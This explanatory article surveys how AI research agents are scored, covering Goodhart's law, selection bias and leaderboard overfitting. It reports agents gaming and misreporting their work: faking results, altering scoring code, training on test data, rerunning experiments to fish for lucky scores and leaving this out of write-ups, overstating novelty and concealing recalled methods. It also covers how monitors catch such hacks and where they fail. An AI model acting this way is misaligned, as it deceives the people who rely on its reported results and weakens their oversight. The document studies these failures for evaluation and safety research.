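Every method in the table sets an exchange rate between the tasks, usually without anyone choosing it. When the score is the share of the gap closed, one point of accuracy is worth 8.3 seconds. If the best human had only cut the time to 80 seconds, a point would be worth 3.3 seconds. Neither rate reflects which improvement matters more to science. Averaging over tasks treats equal steps on the chosen scale as equally valuable, even though a better learning rate may be enough for a large step on Mountain Car and a small step on a well-studied task may take a new idea.

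The average is also a good proxy for research progress only if the tasks are representative of research. Dolan and Moré recommend preferring the program with the higher curve only if the test problems are numerous and representative, and they acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to choose them. Three of MLGym-Bench's 13 tasks are simple games against a fixed opponent, so these games carry 23% of the weight in the combined score. Zhang and colleagues point out that six of RE-Bench's seven tasks concern language models.

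Choosing tasks that a script can score also leaves out some kinds of research. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and excluded surveys, analyses, theory, and experiments that needed too much hardware. They chose their five tasks from the 90 papers that remained. These tasks can still be a good test of experimental work on a single graphics processor, but their average score can't measure an agent's ability to do theory.

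### Rankings and amounts

People can read a combined score as *ordinal*, where only the order matters (60 is better than 40), or as *cardinal*, where the distances also matter (going from 40 to 60 is as much progress as going from 20 to 40). The cardinal reading needs far more support. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a hard mathematics test. A model that solves half the problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show how much better.

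Suppose an agent's accuracy is 50% one year, 75% the next and 87.5% the year after. Accuracy rises by 25 points and then 12.5, so progress seems to be slowing. But the error rate halves each year, which suggests a steady pace. Both measures rank the years in the same order, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which one reflects the pace of research.

Nathani and colleagues treat AUP as more than a ranking when they write that Gemini 1.5 Pro achieves 99% of o1-preview's AUP at about a ninth of the cost. AUP includes an arbitrary constant, so percentages of one model's AUP mean little. GPT-4o achieves 87% by the same calculation, although it failed to beat the baseline on four of the 13 tasks.

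Combining rankings has problems of its own, even if a benchmark only needs to rank agents correctly, as its defenders usually and reasonably argue. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare tasks to voters and models to candidates. Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, then applies. It shows that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One condition is that adding a third candidate should never change the order of the other two. In experiments on 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks disagreed, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking.

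In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such failures in a widely used test of language models. They ranked models by accuracy, speed and brevity on each of 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produced no winner. Cycles like this occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks prevents cycles, but on world history, adding the weak model Llama-2 to the comparison dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

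They also identified conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks one point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested.

Different combined scores can also produce fairly similar rankings. Krsteski and colleagues derived ability scores from 30 agent benchmarks and compared the resulting ranking with that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

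A ranking is more trustworthy when the results are consistent across tasks. In MLGym-Bench, o1-preview's best attempts beat GPT-4o's on 11 of the 13 tasks, so almost any method of combining the scores would put it ahead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on six tasks and lost on seven, and its second place overall depends on details such as where zero falls on a game's reward scale.

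## How optimising a score weakens its link to the goal

An agent that searches hard for a higher score can weaken the score's connection with the goal, whichever score researchers choose. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is too strong for machine learning research, where agents often improve both a score and what it is meant to measure. Whether they do depends on how the connection breaks, which can happen in several ways.

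### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the *regressional* kind, the score is the true quality plus noise, so picking the highest score partly selects for lucky noise. Suppose the true effects of an agent's edits average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Noise accounts for four fifths of the variance (0.04 out of 0.05), so an edit that seems to gain 0.5 points has really gained about 0.1 on average. This problem affects every inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it, as this calculation does.

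*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the score and the goal are correlated over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a shorter kernel run time usually means better engineering, but the shortest times can come from kernels that skip some of the work, like the broken ones at the top of Sakana AI's results. This is harder to anticipate than noise because it doesn't appear in the ordinary results.

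In *causal* Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score directly doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses models that grade written answers. Good answers may tend to be longer because they contain more information, so a grader can learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, models with lower validation loss on web text tend to reason better, largely because more data and computing power improve both. If a research agent lowers the loss by training a model on more pages that look like the validation text, there is no reason to expect the model to reason better.

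*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the (possibly invented) story of officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. A research agent trained to get high scores similarly has a reason to work against its developers' goal, and it may fake a result instead of training a model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this mechanism aside because the models it studied were too weak to use such strategies.

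Repeating a measurement reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for a broken kernel, a padded answer or a faked result, because each can score just as well the second time. These problems need different remedies from noise.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent tries 100 variants of a training script, and all of them have a true accuracy of 95.0%, the same as the baseline. Each score includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so most of the variants score between 94.6% and 95.4%. The agent reports only the best one. On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected result is

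95.0 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 95.5

The agent's apparent half-point gain is entirely luck. This is *selection bias*, the overestimate that comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores as if it were a single measurement. If the agent ran the winner again with fresh noise, the winner would score 95.0% on average.

| Equally good variants tried | Expected lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 points |
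| 100 | 0.50 points |
| 1,000 | 0.65 points |
| 10,000 | 0.77 points |

If the noise follows a bell curve, the lead grows slowly as the search expands, so most of the damage comes early and a huge search isn't much worse than a large one.

The same luck can make a loop like autoresearch record progress when there is none. Suppose an agent scores the baseline once and then tries 100 edits that have no real effect, keeping each one that beats the best score so far. The kth edit has a 1 in (k + 1) chance of beating every earlier score. These chances add up to about 4.2, so the agent will typically log about four improvements.

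Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 100 variants is truly 0.3 points better than the others, it has only about an 18% chance of getting the highest score but a nearly 60% chance of being in the top ten, so a sensible agent would retest the top ten. With 16 new runs for each, the noise in each average falls to 0.2 ÷ √16 = 0.05 points, and a true lead of 0.3 is easy to detect. The retest takes 160 runs, more than the original search.

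### One validation set, many queries

Rerunning a solution with new random seeds doesn't remove the luck that comes from which examples are in the validation set. An agent that submits hundreds of solutions and reacts to each score can gradually fit its choices to those examples.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a contestant can raise a score without any machine learning. The contestant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. The kept submissions agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the combined answers are about 61% correct on those questions but 50% correct on any others. The false gain grows roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n questions, so a hundred times as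 many submissions can make it about ten times as large.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is one point and the best score so far is 80%. If the next submission gets 80.6%, the Ladder still shows 80%. If it gets 81.3%, the Ladder shows 81%, because it also rounds scores. Contestants can't exploit small fluctuations because they never see them. With k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error grows only as (log k ÷ n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k, which raises this bound by about a quarter.

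Blum and Hardt also tried a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. When they applied it to 1,785 real entries in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed, because the contestants had not overfitted much. One reason, they suggest, is that a contestant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is well above the last one is in effect already following the Ladder.

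The autoresearch loop comes close to this, but it has no margin, so it keeps even the smallest improvement. MLGym-Bench offers even less protection because its `validate` command returns test scores every time the agent runs it.

### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much unreliable validation scores lowered an agent's results on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle contests. Their agents wrote many candidate programs and submitted the one with the best validation score, but had often written a better one. When the researchers instead picked the candidate with the best test score, which no real contestant could do, the share of attempts that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. For comparison, improving how the agent searched raised the medal rate on an easier subset from 39.6%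 to 47.7%.

The actual loss is somewhat smaller than 9 to 13 points, because choosing by test score also introduces selection bias, and the candidate with the best test score probably benefited from some luck.

In longer searches, performance peaked early and then declined, which researchers attributed to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026) argued that the main cause was noise in the evaluation. In the earlier set-up, agents split the data themselves, wrote their own validation code and reported their own scores. One candidate could look better than another just because it had an easier split. In one case, a bug in the evaluation code produced a perfect validation score, and no later candidate could beat it.

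They replaced this with a fixed procedure in which agents trained on 80% of the labelled data and a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden 10%. The remaining 10% was used only to choose the final submission. The table shows the agents' average position on the human leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
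| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed procedure, the extra two days helped. Choosing the final program by the score that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the untouched 10% of the data. If the agents had been overfitting their programs to the search data, choosing on the untouched data should have worked clearly better.

That is good evidence against overfitting, but weaker evidence that noise explains the whole gap. The new procedure also stopped agents from inflating their reported scores. The paper lists this inflation as one source of the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of noise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting may become a problem when agents get more computing power.

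### Amazon's book clusters

An agent can follow every rule, measure its score accurately and still optimise the wrong quantity. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Amazon. The researchers ran Karpathy's loop for twelve weeks on two parts of the company's book recommendation system, completing more than 220 experiments.

The first part represents each book by a list of numbers, so that a program can find similar books quickly. Its metric, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books most similar to one they bought. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work. The agents reached 6.90% on the best of 11 evaluation dates and 6.18% on average. The typical improvement was therefore 1.63-fold, which is still large but smaller than the reported peak of 1.82-fold.

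The second part sorts millions of books into a hierarchy by giving each one a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code share a broad cluster, and books with the same first two codes share a narrower one inside it. The main metric was *weighted coherence*:

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity between books in the same cluster at the first three levels. The first level has half of the total weight because customers encounter broad clusters most often. Random clusters scored 0.26, and a version an engineer tuned by hand for two or three days scored 0.348.

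The agent found it could raise coherence by enlarging the *codebook*, the set of codes available at each level. Suppose a million books are spread evenly across the codes. With 50 codes per level, a cluster holds 20,000 books at the first level, 400 at the second and 8 at the third. With 200 codes, it holds 5,000 at the first level and 25 at the second, and the third level has more possible clusters than books. Smaller clusters contain more similar books, so coherence goes up. But at Amazon the deeper levels split into clusters of a single book, which are useless to anyone browsing for similar books.

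The agent could not change the scoring code and did not fake anything. Coherence is a reasonable way to compare two hierarchies whose clusters are about the same size, but the agent could change the size. This is mostly what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, because the agent moved the system out of the range in which higher coherence meant better clusters.

Chandran and colleagues responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of whether the clusters were usable. They now had three criteria: coherence, how well the clusters matched genres, and the size of a typical cluster. None of the 15 runs, which together included more than 150 experiments, met all three. The highest coherence was 0.735, 2.1 times the hand-tuned score, and came after a researcher told the agent to combine the content of the books with data on customer behaviour. However, every later run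 kept the larger codebooks chosen early on, so part of the increase may still come from smaller clusters.

The researchers concluded that the criteria conflict and that tuning could not satisfy them all, so they designed an extra processing step outside the model. One agent's 150 failures were a good enough reason to try something else, and took few resources to produce, though they don't prove that a solution is impossible. The agent never suggested that the metric might be wrong. Chandran and colleagues call this *metric fixation* and regard it as an unsolved problem.

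The agents also had more ordinary problems. One tested a training length of 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions recorded that this had failed. In another run, 11 experiments in a row produced nothing because the scoring program ran out of time. Even so, the researchers estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineering work.

By contrast, an agent in the first system expanded the method's coverage, although nobody had asked for this and it did not raise Recall@6. The agent found that only about 17% of the books had any purchase data and that the existing method left out the rest. It added a way to place those books using their text alone, which made coverage 5.8 times as large. The agent could detect this gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

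Both metrics are proxies for customers' behaviour. Amazon has begun live trials of both systems, but the study does not compare either score with that behaviour.

### How often agents cheat

*Reward hacking* means raising the score in a way the task's designers did not intend, without doing the task. In research tasks, agents have made up results, altered the scoring code, trained on test data and left unfavourable runs out of an average.

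METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how its evaluators looked for reward hacking in OpenAI's o3. On RE-Bench, they began with runs that had suspiciously high scores and found cheating on three groups of tasks. They then read every run on those tasks and found many more cases. A search for unusual scores would have missed most of these, because many attempts to cheat had failed. On another set of tasks, where many scores are pass or fail, METR had a second model look for suspicious runs. The score search and the second model both flagged many honest runs as well.

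*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut that the designers left for them. It has three small prediction tasks, each with a flaw in the data. In one, the records come from several sources, such as individual users, and each source has its own offset that the other data can't predict. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a source's past values instead of learning a general rule. The lookup is useless on a hidden test that contains only new sources.

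Across seven agents, two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking on average. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.0% for GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did, the rate was 46.8%. Hacking was more common on the smallest datasets (70.7%) than on the largest (47.9%), perhaps because real patterns are harder to find in little data.

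Every task contained bait, so these rates don't apply to ordinary research. The definition of reward hacking is also broad, and some of the runs it covers look more like Amazon's clusters than like cheating. The judges could count a run as reward hacking if normal optimisation had led to a solution that did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one. In half of the runs, nobody had told the agents to avoid such shortcuts, and using a user's past values to predict new ones is often good practice.

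In the other half, the instructions warned against several kinds of shortcut, including this one, but the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. For six of the seven agents, another AI judge found signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of the hacked runs. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they went made no difference.

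Prasad and colleagues found much less cheating in Karpathy's original autoresearch. Five agents did not cheat at all, even when the researchers gave them impossible targets or told them that funding depended on the results. Its instructions are detailed, and the agent has many legitimate ways to keep improving the score. In a different set-up, where agents train a small language model to do well on a given test, agents cheated in four of five runs when the rules against specific kinds of cheating were removed, and in none of the four runs with the rules in place.

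*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, also found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions clearly forbade it. The results may differ from BaitBench's because the instructions forbid different things. Training on the test answers is plainly cheating, but using a real pattern in the training data is cheating only if the pattern won't hold later. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also used different models and tasks.

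### How well monitors find it

*HackBench* tests how well AI monitors can find reward hacking, using records of 169 research runs. Agents hacked on their own in 41 of them. Li and colleagues had to create the other 128 examples because agents in their experiments hacked so rarely. They had a language model insert a hack into an honest record and adjust the later output to match.

The monitor has to identify exactly which commands were part of the hack. This is hard because the typical record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and often only one command is at fault. Li and colleagues score the answers by precision (the share of flagged commands that belong to the hack), recall (the share of the hack's commands that the monitor flagged) and F1, which combines them:

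F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the hack is a single command and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%.

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 69.68 | 72.64 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 67.87 | 64.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 54.84 | 68.55 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.66 | 56.55 | 54.10 |
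| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 37.40 | 32.96 |

The best F1, 64.88, is lower than both the precision and the recall of the same model because Li and colleagues compute all three for each run and then average them. It doesn't mean that the monitor detected 65% of cheating runs, because a monitor that flags the wrong command in a cheating run scores zero for that run, even though a person who followed up the warning might still find the hack. Every run in HackBench contains a hack, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm about an honest run, which matters a great deal if hacks are rare in practice.

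Hidden test data can be a simpler way to detect some hacks. In BaitBench's two tasks with numerical predictions, the typical error of a hacked solution was about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.01 for the other solutions. But hidden data doesn't expose every form of cheating. Li and colleagues mention agents that had to improve a basic language model and instead submitted one that someone else had already trained to follow instructions. Such a model does perform better, so the only way to detect the cheating is to check where the model came from.

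### When more search helps

The harm a search does depends partly on how common extreme errors in the score are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher M still means a higher G on average, and further search at worst wastes effort. If very large errors are more common than very large values of G, G can fall as M rises among the highest-scoring options.

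Even a rare bug can weaken the link between a score and the goal when an agent optimises the score. Suppose the true quality of an agent's programs has a standard deviation of one point. The score matches true quality exactly, except that one program in 1,000 has a bug that gives it a perfect score. These buggy programs are of average quality, and the agent picks the program with the highest score.

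| Programs tried | Chance that a buggy one wins | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0 points |

Searching more programs helps up to a point somewhere between 100 and 200, and then does harm. Here, inspecting the winning program helps more than any improvement to the search. If someone catches and discards every buggy winner, the gain from searching 1,000 programs rises from 1.2 points to 3.2.

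When the scoring is sound, agents can optimise a score for a long time without weakening its link to the goal. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus on eight tasks, from census data to image generation. The agents worked for up to several hundred rounds against the same validation set, and their scores on untouched data tracked their validation scores throughout. In another experiment, agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, a stricter form of the Ladder. They did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores.

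One-bit replies also make it possible to bound how much the agent can overfit the validation data. With 50 queries and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies leading up to the seventh improvement, so the validation data can lead the agent to at most that many different models. With 5,000 validation examples, luck is unlikely to shift the accuracy of even one of them by more than 4.7 points. A sharper calculation lowered this bound to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and the stage of the search. The actual gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

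Bertran and colleagues think overfitting is rare because good solutions are usually easy to describe. To test this, they had a model summarise each successful solution in at most 32 tokens, which leaves little room for the quirks of particular validation examples. They then gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The new agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. One recipe for a language model, with about 30 changed settings, still worked when they cut its description to 16 tokens, but not when they cut it to 8.

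The same agents did overfit when the researchers tried to make them, by giving them the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. For 38 of the 102 solutions the researchers checked, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. New agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce these gains. By treating failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting, the researchers identified all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

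These experiments show that a score can hold up on new data of the same kind, but not that it measures the right thing. Amazon's clusters would probably have passed the same test, since a larger codebook also makes the clusters smaller and more coherent for new books.

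## Whether higher scores have meant research contributions

Tests on held-out data can show whether a gain is real, but not whether it amounts to a discovery. Researchers can check for discovery by giving agents a problem that people have already solved, hiding the solution, and comparing the agents' results with it. Two groups did this with strong models in 2026, and none of their agents matched the human work. In the same year, other agents beat experienced researchers on tasks with a clear score.

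### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built *InnovationEval* to test whether agents can discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The method to match was *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), a post-training method new to both main models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

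In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model often gets just one reward per attempt, such as whether its program passed the tests. SDPO also uses feedback such as error messages. After a failed attempt, the model recomputes the probability of each token in that attempt, this time with the feedback in its input. Training then moves the model's predictions without feedback towards its predictions with feedback.

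Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method as its baseline. It had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments, interpret them and decide when to stop. The main result is the gain of the agent's method over the baseline as a share of SDPO's gain, the same kind of calculation that MLRC-Bench uses.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, so it should be compared with a baseline trained for just as long. At similar running times, and excluding gains outside the task's scope, the share was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

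When their ideas failed, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually make a useless method look good. This is selection bias, and the transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how much it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

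Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of the work. They described elaborate mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods that the agents' reasoning had drawn on. New training runs would expose an inflated score, but someone who knows the literature has to catch an old idea presented as new. Owen and Bye point out that needing such checks reduces the value of using the agents.

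#### When the agents knew the answer

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, since both showed signs of recalling its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the word "SDPO". Because Astra was mostly recalling existing work, judging the agents by score alone would wrongly rank it as the most innovative.

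Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and also fell short of the published result. So the agents lacked ideas and also had trouble making a known idea work. People often have this trouble too, because a paper rarely contains every detail that made its method succeed.

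The agents are compared with SDPO, a human method that worked well enough to publish. Many researchers were trying to improve post-training at the time, and most of their ideas presumably did less well. A typical research team with the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to match SDPO, so a result of 15% doesn't mean that an agent is 15% as good as a researcher. Even so, nobody could have replaced the SDPO paper by running one of these agents. Owen and Bye have tested only one target method so far, and they say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

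### The shadow evaluations

The agents in InnovationEval could measure how well they were doing, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used problems without a single number to improve. Agents worked on the main research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's result as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent shadows the original study without seeing it.

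One question, called Personas, was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new, unlabelled data made the model less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a program that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and credit for graphics processors. It could ask AI reviewers to comment on its drafts.

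The human authors gave the Personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its AUROC dropped to 0.60 on real changes. AUROC is the chance that an alarm gives a harmful case a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5.

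The work had some value. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews, and thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas. The agent in the Personas project also made a possibly interesting finding. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. If other researchers confirm it, this result is a small contribution to knowledge, even though the paper was a clear reject.

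#### Five ways to fail

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five main causes of failure.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what good research requires | Both agents dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Little creativity after a setback | When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
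| No way back from a dead end | The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and never changed direction again, with more than 100 hours left |
| Poor awareness of time and money | Both agents spent less than half of their budget for the language model, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline |
| Instruction drift | The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both final papers were over the page limit |

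The agents always started with their most ambitious hypothesis, but they tested each one badly and gave it up quickly, so they ended with their least interesting one. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools.

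By contrast, the engineering went well. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators had also given the papers a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept.

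Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with claims that would have made attractive papers, but withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. In the Personas project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge noticed each time.

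This is very different from InnovationEval, where both agents looked for lucky runs. Having no single score to raise may explain some of the difference, because rerunning an experiment does little to improve a review when the reviewer thinks the question is badly chosen. But the two studies also used different models and instructions, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

#### How much two cases can show

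Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some core members of the team are known for thinking that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon, and the team acknowledges that this could have affected how it designed the study and read the logs. The team brought in collaborators with other views and released the reviews, and it is releasing logs as the original papers become public.

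Bias probably doesn't explain the grades. The agents' own reviewers also rejected the papers, and the TabPFN alarm did much worse on real data regardless of who graded it. The cause of the failures is less clear. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one project and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory each time. The set-up also required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

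To see whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. Sol did better in that it found a dataset with real changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small, and it contributed nothing new. It had the opposite budget problem from Opus 4.8 and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It began testing a candidate at scale only after most of the money was gone, which left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The team couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, Fable 5's result there may understate what the model could do.

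The human authors had worked for months and used far more computing time, so the study compares six days of an agent's work with a finished paper. It doesn't show what a person could have done in six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, because both main agents left most of their money unspent and the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments, not their number.

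### Other evidence on ideas and reliability

Benchmarks with a fixed metric had already shown that impressive ideas don't always produce better results. On MLRC-Bench, the 2025 set of seven conference competitions, the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate how innovative the agents' solutions were, and the ratings had almost no relation to the measured gains. The model may have judged innovation poorly, or some of the new ideas may not have improved performance. Agents that received ideas from people didn't consistently do better, which fits Fable 5's failure despite having the SDPO paper.

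An agent may also be able to produce a good result but rarely do so. In ResearchGym, where agents try to match five published papers, an agent built on GPT-5 beat the supplied baseline in only 1 of 15 runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues divided the work into smaller tasks, and the agent completed about a quarter of them on average. Yet in one run it did better than the original paper, which the conference had selected as one of its best. A report of that run alone would have made the agent look like an excellent researcher. The failures in the other runs resembled those in the shadow evaluations and included impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak hypotheses.

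On FML-bench, a benchmark of basic machine learning problems such as fairness and learning without forgetting, agents that explored a wider variety of ideas tended to improve the score more than agents that kept refining one idea. This correlation may not be causal, since a more capable model might both vary its ideas more and implement them better. But it is consistent with the logs of the shadow evaluations, where the agents settled on one direction within hours.

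A higher score also does not always come from a better idea. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both beat their starting point, an earlier record, but most of their gain came from shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable did better, partly by changing how the network summarises its image features and how the processor runs the code. The post reports 200 measurements of each solution, so none of these gains is likely to be due to chance, but another researcher could learn much more from some of them than from others.

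#### Scores and real work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met about 65% of the standards set for them. They give several reasons why high benchmark scores don't always mean equally useful work. Test designers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the tests.

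A second round in November suggests that models with similar overall scores can perform differently on real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra was 17 percentage points behind on Epoch's tasks. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tasks cover much more than machine learning, so they are indirect evidence about research agents.

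A similar gap exists in software. METR asked maintainers of several software projects to review changes that AI agents had written and that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Automatic tests can check what a program does, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards.

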